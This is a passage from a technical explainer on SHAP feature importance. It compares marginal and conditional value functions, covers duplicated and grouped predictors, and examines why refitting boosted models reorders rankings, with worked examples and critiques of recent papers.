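Now let $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 0$ and $r = 0.9$, so that the model ignores the second predictor. Marginal SHAP gives $x_1$ and 0. Conditional SHAP gives $x_1 - 0.45x_2$ and $0.45x_2$. The average size of a standard normal number is 0.80, and $x_1 - 0.45x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.63, so the mean absolute values are:

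| | Predictor the model uses | Predictor the model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.80 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The unused predictor gains credit because it helps to predict the one the model uses. This can look strange for a single person. Someone with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ gets the average prediction, 0, yet conditional SHAP gives +0.45 to $x_2$, which the model does not use, and −0.45 to $x_1$, which it does. If we knew only $x_2$, we would expect a prediction of 0.9, and learning $x_1$ lowers that to 0.

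With only these two predictors, the choice of value function cannot reverse the ranking. The difference between their mean squared conditional values is $(b_1^2 - b_2^2)(1 - r^2)$, so correlation narrows the gap but never changes its sign. With a third predictor, the ranking can depend on the value function. If $0.7x_3$ is added to the model, with $x_3$ also standard normal but independent of the others, the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_3$ is 0.56 under both value functions. It ranks second under marginal SHAP, where the highest value is 0.80, and first under conditional SHAP, where the next highest is 0.50.

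Chen and colleagues derive the conditional values for linear models with any number of normally distributed predictors. Their example is the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with all three predictors equal to 1. If the predictors are independent, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If the last two have a correlation of 0.9, the formula above gives them values of 2.45 and 2.55, which hides most of the difference between their coefficients.

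### Age and creatinine again

In the tree for 100 patients, the 15 patients with high creatinine have an average prediction of 7.33, which is the conditional expectation when only high creatinine is known. With only age known it is 5.5, and the older patient with high creatinine gets

$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(5.5 - 3.4) + (10 - 7.33)\bigr] = 2.38$$

$$\phi_{\text{creatinine}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(7.33 - 3.4) + (10 - 5.5)\bigr] = 4.22$$

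| | Age | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 3.45 | 3.15 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP (marginal) | 3.15 | 3.45 |
| Conditional SHAP | 2.38 | 4.22 |

Creatinine leads by much more under conditional SHAP because a high level makes it much more likely that a patient is over 65. The share is two thirds among patients with high creatinine, but the path-dependent variant still uses 40 percent. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (Zhou, Chen and Hu, 2022) proposes a fix. The method approximates the original model with a small tree and, at each split on an unknown predictor, fits another model that predicts the branch from the known predictors. For this tree, the fitted model would replace the 40 percent with two thirds.

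On real data, the two TreeSHAP variants sometimes produce almost the same ranking even when predictors are strongly correlated. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) used XGBoost to predict whether students would answer the next question correctly. Some of the 13 predictors had correlations of up to 0.92, but the Spearman correlations between rankings were at least 0.989, both between the two variants and across repeated training runs. With 13 predictors, 0.989 corresponds to two swaps of neighbouring predictors. Padi and colleagues call this agreement a diagnostic and not a remedy, because the sizes of the SHAP values can still differ. Neither variant computes conditional SHAP, so the agreement is also little guide to conditional SHAP values.

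### Patients who cannot exist

Marginal SHAP never credits a predictor that the model ignores, but computing it means running the model on combinations of values that may not occur in reality. Suppose a model uses height, weight and body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. A patient who is 1.60 m tall and weighs 51 kg has an index of 20. When the index is treated as unknown, the marginal function keeps this patient's height and weight but takes the index from another patient, perhaps 35, which is impossible at that height and weight. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a similar example in which one predictor is the product of two others.

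Strong correlation can cause nearly the same problem even when no exact formula links the predictors. If two standard normal predictors have a correlation of 0.9, they differ by more than 1.34 in only 0.3 percent of real cases. They differ by that much in 34 percent of combinations when the two values come from different people.

No training case constrains what a model predicts for such combinations. Two models can therefore agree on every real person and still get different marginal SHAP values. Consider a population of 50 men, 40 women who are not pregnant and 10 pregnant women. Tree A splits only on pregnancy and predicts a risk score of 5 for pregnant people and 1 for everyone else. Tree B splits on sex first, predicts 1 for all men, and then splits the women on pregnancy, with the same scores of 5 and 1. The trees disagree only about pregnant men, for whom tree A predicts 5 and tree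 B predicts 1. For a pregnant woman, the SHAP values are:

| | Sex | Pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, tree A | 0 | 3.6 |
| Marginal SHAP, tree B | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Conditional SHAP, either tree | 0.2 | 3.4 |

In tree B, sex gets a value of 1.0 only because of the predictions for pregnant men. Conditional SHAP avoids this problem and gives both trees the same explanation. But it also gives sex some credit in tree A, which never uses it.

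A dishonest developer can exploit these unrealistic combinations. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

### The case for each value function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal SHAP with an argument about cause and effect inside the computer. They separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers that go into the model. Real weight may affect real blood pressure, but changing the number for weight leaves the number for blood pressure as it was, and only the numbers determine the output. To measure what one input does, we should therefore set it by hand and average over the others as they normally occur, which is what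 the marginal function does. (This is an intervention on the model's inputs. It does not show what would happen to the patient after losing weight.)

Their example has two binary predictors that are always equal, and a model that returns the first one. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives the second predictor 0.25, although changing that predictor never changes the model's output. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game rather than the model, and in the conditional game, learning the second predictor's value changes the expected output.

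Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue for conditional SHAP in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They think an explanation that ignores correlation can be very wrong, even for a linear model, and they developed several ways to estimate the conditional distribution. One assumes that the predictors are jointly normal. Another gives more weight to training cases that resemble the person on the known predictors. The second works well when few predictors are known, so one of their methods uses it for up to three known predictors and the normal distribution for more.

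They tested that combination on XGBoost models with ten skewed and correlated predictors. Its average error was 0.20, compared with 1.18 for both Kernel SHAP and path-dependent TreeSHAP. They also explained an XGBoost model's predictions of mortgage default, which used 28 predictors. For one customer, the group of predictors that raised the risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

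Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations, which favoured marginal SHAP, but each team used its own definition as the correct answer. Aas and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the true conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the truth as each coefficient times the predictor's difference from its mean, which is the formula for marginal SHAP in those models. The simulations therefore show how well software estimates a chosen target, but not which target is better.

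Chen and colleagues let the choice of value function depend on the application, and they compared the two functions on two tasks. The first task was to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan, using logistic regression. For each applicant, they ranked the predictors by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a predictor to its average. The result still shows that marginal SHAP suits an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responds to.

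The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, chosen at random. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one predictor from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. If the lasso picks the wrong gene from a correlated group, conditional SHAP still gives some credit to the right one. This is better evidence than the loan test because the correct answer did not come from either definition of SHAP.

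Chen and colleagues also replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weight over correlated predictors, and computed marginal SHAP for that model. This approach found about as many of the genes as conditional SHAP did for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

Conditional SHAP can also help auditors detect whether a model depends, through other predictors, on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out, because it can give credit to the missing attribute. However, Chen and colleagues note that a simple analysis of correlations would also find such substitutes.

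A ranking of the predictors a fitted model uses should be based on marginal SHAP, for the reasons Janzing and colleagues give. Conditional SHAP is more useful for choosing candidates to study further, when leaving out a relevant predictor is worse than including an irrelevant one. It still explains only the model's predictions, so if the model has not captured the information a predictor carries about the disease, conditional SHAP will not show it either.

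### Copies of the same predictor

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. They object to conditional SHAP partly because its values depend on which columns are treated as players, even if the predictions stay the same.

The stroke patient from the first section shows this. Coming first or second, blood pressure added 0.6 or 1.0 and age added 1.0 or 1.4, which gave SHAP values of 0.8 and 1.2. Now list the same blood pressure reading twice. The second copy to arrive adds nothing, and age comes before both copies in only a third of the orders. The formulas of Kumar and colleagues then give

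$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(1.0) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1.4) = 1.27, \qquad \phi_{\text{pressure}} = \phi_{\text{copy}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1.0) = 0.37$$

Blood pressure's credit falls from 0.8 to 0.37 because part of it goes to its copy. Together the two receive only 0.73, and age gains the missing 0.07, although the copy contains no new information.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that when a model uses only one of $m$ predictors that all carry the same information, conditional SHAP gives each of them $1/m$ of the credit. They also prove that the sign of an ignored predictor's SHAP value can depend on the dataset. In the linear example, the ignored predictor's SHAP value was $(r/2)\,x_2$, so every one of those values changes sign if the same model is applied in a population where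 the correlation is −0.9 instead of 0.9.

They then added exact duplicates of predictors to EMBER-2018, a dataset for detecting malicious Windows programs, and measured how much SHAP importance the originals lost. When 20 predictors were duplicated in a LightGBM model, the originals' total importance fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5 percent, and the copies received 2.26. Accuracy stayed the same. Across tests with up to 100 duplicates, the originals lost a median of 44 percent with LightGBM and 29 percent with XGBoost. With XGBoost, some groups of predictors lost over 80 percent, while others gained importance.

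The loss of 49.5 percent is almost exactly the half that the rule predicts for one copy, but the experiment probably does not confirm the rule. Mohseni and colleagues do not name the SHAP variant they used. If it was TreeSHAP, the usual choice for these models, a copy can get credit only when some tree splits on it, so the models must have been retrained with the copies included, although the paper describes them as fixed. Marginal SHAP, too, would give the copies nothing if the model were truly fixed. The paper's explanation also suggests retraining, since it attributes the differences between LightGBM and XGBoost to how each program chooses splits among duplicates. The experiment therefore seems to mix the division of credit in a fixed model with changes in the model itself.

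Readers of a ranking face a similar problem in both cases. If a dataset has three measures of blood pressure and one of age, blood pressure can look less important than it is because its credit is spread over three rows of the ranking.

### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested whether importance rankings recover the true order of the predictors. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 predictors, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise. The predictors were independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network, and explained each with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance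 and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one predictor. They repeated this 500 times.

For the top ten predictors, the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking and the ranking by the true coefficients was close to 1 when the predictors were independent. When the predictors were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had a negative one. For ten predictors, a rank correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a typical shift of about 1.8 places, and 0.3 to about 3.4 places. In many runs, at least one of the three most important predictors dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

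Cickovic and Serafino conclude that correlation makes these methods unreliable for identifying which predictors drive a model. However, they compared the rankings with the coefficients that generated the data, and a fitted model may use the predictors differently. For example, a boosted model might rely on one predictor where the true formula uses another that is correlated with it. A SHAP ranking that was accurate for the fitted model would then still score badly.

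Their linear regression helps to show the difference. For a linear model, the marginal importance of a predictor is

$$I_j = |\beta_j| \times \mathbb{E}\,|X_j - \mu_j|$$

where $\mu_j$ is the predictor's mean. The correlations with other predictors do not appear in this formula. If all predictors have the same spread, ranking them by marginal SHAP is the same as ranking them by the size of their fitted coefficients. With 50,000 rows, those coefficients should also be accurate. Even if the other predictors explain 90 percent of a predictor's variance, its coefficient has a standard error of only 0.014 times the standard deviation of the noise (for a predictor with a standard deviation of 1). Correlation alone should therefore hardly disturb the marginal SHAP ranking of the linear regression, unless the noise is very large or the true coefficients are nearly equal.

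If that ranking was poor, another possible cause is that the correlated predictors had different spreads, so a large coefficient did not necessarily mean a large effect on the predictions. Another is that the analysis used conditional SHAP, whose values differ from the coefficients by design when predictors are correlated. Cickovic and Serafino don't state the predictors' spreads or the SHAP variant, but they describe conditional SHAP as difficult to scale, which suggests that they used a marginal version.

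The simulation is still a useful warning, because many researchers read a SHAP ranking as the order of the true coefficients, and this can be badly wrong when predictors are correlated. One could check whether the error comes from SHAP or from the model by also computing SHAP values for the true formula. If those values give the right order and the boosted model's values do not, the error comes from the model.

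### Ranking groups of predictors

Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting importance for groups of related predictors. The simplest way is to first add up the members' SHAP values within each case, as with the one-hot columns for region. In the linear example with $x_3$, the SHAP values of the two correlated predictors sum to $x_1$ under both value functions. Their joint importance is 0.80, compared with 0.56 for $x_3$, so both value functions now rank the pair above $x_3$.

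Grouping can also reveal large effects that cancel out. If a model predicts $x_1 - x_2$ and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, marginal SHAP gives each an importance of 0.80, but their values usually nearly offset each other, so the pair's importance is only 0.36. The opposite can happen with conditional SHAP, which may spread credit so thinly over many correlated predictors that none ranks in the top ten. Aas and colleagues point out that the group may still rank there when its values are added up.

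Aas and colleagues group predictors using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. They define the distance between two predictors as $1 - |\tau|$, so strongly correlated predictors are close whether the correlation is positive or negative. An algorithm then repeatedly merges the two closest groups, starting with each predictor in its own group. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. This method sorted the 28 predictors of mortgage default into 12 groups.

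Summing does not fully undo the effect of copies, as the total of 0.73 for blood pressure showed. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) instead treats each group as a single player in Shapley's formula. With age as one player and both copies of blood pressure as the other, the values return to 1.2 and 0.8. Grouping also requires far fewer subsets when there are many predictors. With 50 predictors in five groups, the formula for each value has 16 terms instead of $2^{49}$.

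Jullum and colleagues prove that the conditional SHAP values of the predictors in a group sum to the value computed for the group as a whole if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent of each other. For marginal SHAP, the first condition is enough, but a boosted model with interactions between groups usually violates it.

Owen values give a result for each group and for each predictor within it. They average over only those orders in which the members of a group join one after another. For the stroke patient, the four such orders give age 1.2 and each copy of blood pressure 0.4. The copies add up to 0.8, so the duplicate no longer takes credit away from the group. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* discusses Owen values and group-level values as ways to reduce the difference between marginal and conditional SHAP.

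None of these methods determines which predictors to group. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard and suggest trying several groupings, based either on correlation or on meaning, such as putting all laboratory tests together. In data like those of Cickovic and Serafino, with 50 predictors and many weak correlations, there may be no clear boundaries between groups. If the groups are still correlated with each other, the marginal method still combines values from different people, and the conditional method still shares credit across groups.

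A group's importance also depends on how many predictors it contains. Ten independent predictors with a coefficient of 0.2 each have an importance of 0.16 individually and 0.50 as a group. The group would therefore rank above a single predictor with an importance of 0.40, although each member matters far less. Grouping also loses detail that a reader may want. For the older patient with high creatinine, a combined value of 6.6 for age and creatinine is correct under every value function, but a doctor cannot tell from it whether the kidneys are the problem.

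## Why refitting a boosted model can reorder its predictors

Two analysts can fit XGBoost to the same patients with the same settings and get different rankings if the program draws a random sample of rows or columns for each tree. When predictors are correlated, the rankings can differ a lot even though the models predict almost equally well. Choosing the right SHAP variant does not prevent this, because each ranking may correctly describe its own model.

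### How a one percent lead becomes a three-to-one ranking

Suppose the perimeter and the area of a tumour have a correlation of 0.98 and are equally informative in the population. In one invented training sample, perimeter has by chance a slightly larger covariance with the outcome, 1.00 compared with 0.99 for area. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each round of boosting add a straight line in one predictor instead of a tree, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each round uses the predictor that has the larger covariance with the current residuals.

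In round one it picks perimeter. This removes 0.100 of perimeter's covariance, and because area carries nearly the same information, it also removes 0.098 of area's. Area is still slightly behind, so the program picks perimeter again:

| Rounds completed | Perimeter | Area | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.9900 | perimeter |
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.8920 | perimeter |
| 2 | 0.8100 | 0.8038 | perimeter |
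| 6 | 0.5314 | 0.5308 | perimeter |
| 7 | 0.4783 | 0.4787 | area |
| 8 | 0.4314 | 0.4309 | perimeter |

Boosting selects perimeter in the first seven rounds, then alternates between perimeter and area. The model approaches 0.75 times perimeter plus 0.25 times area, so perimeter ends up with three times the SHAP importance of area. If area had started with the one percent lead, the ratio would have been reversed. The predictions of these two models have a correlation of 0.995, so comparing their accuracy would hardly distinguish them.

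According to Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, the first tree that splits on one of several correlated predictors removes part of the signal those predictors share. They say the remaining signal slightly favours the predictor already used, so later trees keep splitting on it.

The worked example by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads only partly supports the idea that going first gives a predictor a lasting advantage. In the example, the outcome depends only on predictor A, and B is correlated with A. After a first step on A, another step on A reduces the error $1/\rho^2$ times as much as a step on B, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them, or 1.23 times as much at a correlation of 0.9. But the ratio is the same before the first step, so the example explains why a better predictor stays ahead, not how going first creates an advantage. They also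 concede that linear boosting alternates between A and B when the two contribute equally. In the table above, perimeter also has the advantage because of its small lead in the sample. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads suggest that the thresholds, depth and random column selection of real trees turn a head start into a lasting advantage, and they rely on experiments to support this.

### What happens with more trees

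One experiment simulated five equally important predictors with a correlation of 0.9 and measured the share of the group's SHAP importance that went to the top-ranked predictor. This share grew steadily as trees were added to a single model, but stayed flat when the same number of trees was divided among several independently trained models and the SHAP values were averaged.

A larger simulation had 5,000 cases and 50 predictors, in ten groups of five. The models were refitted 50 times, each time on newly generated data, and stability was defined as the average Spearman correlation between the resulting rankings. When predictors in the same group had a correlation of 0.9, a single model with about 15,000 trees had a stability of 0.938. The usual workflow of trying 30 settings and keeping the best model had a stability of 0.958.

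They take this as strong evidence that the sequence of trees causes the instability. However, the two figures were 0.955 and 0.972 when the predictors were uncorrelated, so correlation does not explain most of the gap. The large model also predicted worse, with a typical error of 0.73 compared with 0.61, which suggests overfitting. A model with more trees fits more of the chance differences between predictors, and the independently trained models in the first experiment had fewer trees each. Overfitting could therefore also explain part of the growing concentration. Under either explanation, adding trees to one model does not make its ranking more trustworthy.

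### Many good models for the same data

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 about the fact that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set collects all models of a given type whose expected error is close to the lowest possible:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{f : L(f) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,L(f^*)\}$$

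Here $L$ is the expected error, $f^*$ is the best model, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance such as 5 percent. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed studying a predictor's importance across this whole set. Their measure, model reliance, is a model's error after shuffling the predictor divided by its error before. Dong and Rudin (2020) collected these values for all predictors and all good models into a "variable importance cloud".

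Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022) replaced the shuffling with SAGE values in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*. They tested their method, ShapleyVIC, by predicting death from 21 predictors in the records of 20,000 intensive care patients from the MIMIC database. They used logistic regression and drew random coefficients around those of the best model until they had 350 models within the 5 percent tolerance. Creatinine ranked 14th by mean absolute SHAP in the best model, but it was among the top seven predictors in 19 of the 350 models. A researcher who happened to fit one of those 19 models, which were almost as accurate as the best one, could have reported creatinine as a leading predictor of death.

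Ning and colleagues also analysed 7,214 records of US defendants to predict new offences within two years. Race ranked second of six predictors by SHAP in the best logistic regression. Across 350 good models, its average SAGE value was slightly negative, and the 95 percent interval for its value in a further model included zero. The predictors are barely correlated, so correlation cannot be the main reason for this change. Part of the change may come from switching from SHAP to SAGE, which measures only how much a predictor contributes to accuracy.

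Both examples probably exaggerate what an ordinary refit would do. Ning and colleagues deliberately searched for coefficients far from the best ones, and a training program would rarely return such models. The Rashomon set contains every ranking the data allow, but refitting produces only some of them.

### Why no ranking can agree with every good model

If good models disagree about two predictors, no single ranking can match them all. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, state this as a theorem about three properties:

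- Faithful: if a model gives predictor $j$ more importance than $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for all the models.
- Complete: for every two predictors, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that there are two good models, $f$ and $f'$, with $I_j(f) > I_k(f)$ and $I_k(f') > I_j(f')$, where $I_j(f)$ is the importance of predictor $j$ in model $f$. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

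To prove it, suppose that a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two predictors first, say $j$. (The argument for $k$ is the same.) Because it is stable, it also puts $j$ first for $f'$. But $f'$ gives more importance to $k$, so a faithful ranking would have to put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call Arrow's theorem on voting much deeper than their own result. It is harder to establish when good models do disagree. They show that this must happen if two predictors play exactly the same role in the population and the type of model has no built-in preference between them. If a model relies more on the first predictor, swapping the two columns gives a new model that has the same expected error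 but relies more on the second.

Real predictors are never exactly interchangeable, so how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how close to interchangeable they are. If a model predicts stroke from age and shoe size, nearly all refits will put age first, and a ranking of those two can in practice be faithful, stable and complete. The perimeter and area of the same tumour are much closer to interchangeable, so refits can reverse their order.

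### What the proof checker verified

Caraker and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. The impossibility theorem depends on none of these axioms, only on the assumption that good models disagree. Through the checks, they also found two contradictions in an early version of the axioms and fixed them.

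The numerical predictions do depend on axioms. One is that a predictor's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. Another sets those numbers for a model with $T$ trees and a correlation of $\rho$: the predictor that the first tree uses gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits, and every other predictor in its group gets $(1-\rho^2)\,T/(2-\rho^2)$. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of

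$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Lean confirms that this ratio follows from the axioms, but it cannot confirm that XGBoost obeys them. Caraker and colleagues measured the ratio of split counts in simulated data:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees with one split | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
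| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the predicted ratio is four to eight times too high. With deep trees, most of the imbalance already appears at a correlation of 0.3, where the theory predicts almost none. The first axiom also holds only approximately. On real data, the SHAP importance per split differed between predictors by about 35 percent for one-split trees and 66 percent for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues call their bounds order-of-magnitude predictions and fit a correction factor that works fairly well for one-split trees. For the deeper trees that most researchers use, the formula does not reliably estimate how lopsided a ranking is.

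### How often the order flips

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe 569 tumours with 30 predictors. Worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48 percent, meaning that 48 percent of model pairs ranked them in opposite orders. The maximum flip rate is about 50 percent, which occurs when the models split evenly between the two orders, but a 60–40 split is enough to produce 48 percent.

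| Predictors | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The order can flip when two predictors are both correlated and similarly important. The last row shows that a high correlation alone is not enough. In that dataset of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and their order was stable.

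Each of the 50 breast cancer models used a different split into training and test cases, so these rates partly reflect changes in the data. With one fixed split, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 of 435. The seed matters only if training involves chance. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random selection of rows and columns and kept the data fixed, all 50 models gave the same ranking. Doing this makes the ranking reproducible, but the order of predictors with nearly equal importance is no better supported, and a small change in the data can reverse it.

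Refitting can also change the explanation of a single case. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 XGBoost models in a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income. For 43 percent of the rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on the model.

They also surveyed 77 public datasets, fitting 20 XGBoost models with different seeds to each. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5, three or more of the 20 models ranked the two in the opposite order from the majority. (If three models differ from the other 17, about 27 percent of all pairs of models rank the two predictors differently.) Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent among datasets with fewer than 20 predictors and 93 percent among those with 20 or more.

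This survey counts a dataset as unstable if even one pair of predictors changes order, including a pair at the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more predictors have more pairs, and so more chances to be counted as unstable. The survey therefore does not show that two thirds of published rankings are wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* incorrectly presents the 68 percent in its introduction as the share of datasets in which the most important predictor changes.

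Caraker and colleagues describe 68 percent as a lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. They calculate a 32 percent chance of detecting a pair at their 10 percent threshold and a 60 percent chance when 15 percent of models disagree, but in some places they give about 60 percent as the chance at the threshold. A pair in which only 5 percent of models disagree still has a 7.5 percent chance of looking unstable, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs would probably contain at least one that does. The result also depends on the depth, number and learning rate of the trees. As these settings changed, between four and six of the eight datasets tested this way were unstable.

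### Neural networks, linear models and boosted trees

Refitting can also reorder a neural network's predictors. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained neural networks on resampled data from 4,434 participants in the Framingham heart study. They predicted coronary heart disease from sex, age, cholesterol, body mass index, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The two blood pressures were the top two predictors by SHAP in one network but ranked at the bottom in some others. A cardiologist who saw only one network's ranking could conclude that blood pressure matters most or that it hardly matters, depending on the network. However, the networks were trained on different samples of patients, and a boosted model might have varied less.

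Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, compared several types of model that used 47 predictors to classify 5,964 shipments of medical goods as going by air or by land and sea. Over 20 seeds, each with a new split of the data, the top five predictors of the boosted trees had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.80. Two lists of five that differ in one predictor have an overlap of 0.67, so most refits changed at most one of the top five. The overlap was 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for one of the neural networks.

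The rest of the ranking was less stable. Across all 47 predictors, the Spearman correlation between refits was 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree ensembles, compared with 0.917 for logistic regression. Many predictors had almost no importance in the tree ensembles, and their order was mostly noise. Here the boosted trees' leading predictors were more trustworthy than the full-list correlation suggests.

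Different types of model agreed much less. After averaging each type's importance over the 20 seeds, Balfaqih and Arief found a mean top-five overlap of 0.44 between types, or about three shared predictors out of five. Logistic regression relied heavily on the destination country, especially Nigeria and Zambia, while the tree ensembles relied on quantity, price, weight and value. The boosted trees were 86.7 percent accurate and logistic regression 84.3 percent. Averaging removes most of the variation between seeds, so refitting the models more times would not remove this disagreement.

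*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports a similar pattern from 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets. Even when two models predicted the same class, the Spearman correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of comparisons. Most of this disagreement was between different types of model, such as trees and linear models, partly because a linear model cannot represent interactions and has to spread their effect over other terms. But predicting the same class is a weak form of agreement. If one model gives a defendant a 51 percent risk of reoffending and another gives 99 percent, both predict "yes", but their explanations should differ.

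### Averaging over refits

If chance decides which of two similar predictors a model favours, averaging over many models should even it out. DASH, short for diversified aggregation of SHAP, is a method of this kind from *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. It has four main steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree sees only 10 to 50 percent of the predictors, so it often has to do without the favourite in a correlated group.
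2. Discard the models that predict clearly worse than the best one.
3. From the rest, choose up to 30 that rely on different predictors.
4. Average the chosen models' SHAP values for each case and predictor, and compute mean absolute SHAP from the averages.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads compared its stability with that of a single tuned model and of a plain average over 30 models that differ only in their seed:

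| Data | Single tuned model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Averaging raised the mean correlation from 0.958 to 0.977, which is more than half of the possible improvement. The maximum is about 0.990 because each of the ten groups in the simulation contains five equally important predictors, whose order is random even if every run sorts the groups perfectly. Agreement on the top five predictors rose more, from 0.55 to 0.86 with DASH and 0.92 with the plain average.

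On the breast cancer data, where 21 pairs of predictors have correlations above 0.9, a single model's ranking was barely reproducible (0.376). That figure reflects differences in settings as well as in the seed, because each run searched through 30 settings and kept the best model. Searching through 200 settings did not improve reproducibility (0.339). By contrast, Padi and colleagues' rankings barely changed with retraining, although some of their predictors were also strongly correlated. The benefit of averaging therefore varies widely, and for California housing it was too small to distinguish from chance.

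Most of the benefit comes from averaging itself. On the linear data, the plain average did as well as DASH, and a random choice among the better models came close. DASH did better on the nonlinear, breast cancer and superconductor data. But on the superconductor data, taking the models with the best validation scores gave a stability of 0.976, higher than DASH's.

Averaging reduces the variation in predictor importance that comes from the sample less than the variation that comes from the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads measured both by crossing seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds. Compared with a single tuned model, DASH reduced the variation due to the model by 86 percent and the variation due to the data by 31 percent.

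### One large ensemble or many models

According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Paillard and colleagues (2025) advise computing SHAP values for one large ensemble instead of combining explanations, because a single ensemble has one consistent explanation.

The value of this advice depends on how the ensemble is built. The evidence is mostly against the advice when the ensemble is a single boosted model with many trees. In the linear simulation, a model with 2,000 trees had a stability of 0.956, about the same as the ordinary tuned model, and one with 15,000 trees did worse. On the superconductor data, the largest model's stability was 0.721, compared with 0.840 for the tuned model. On the California housing data, however, the single large model had more stable rankings than DASH.

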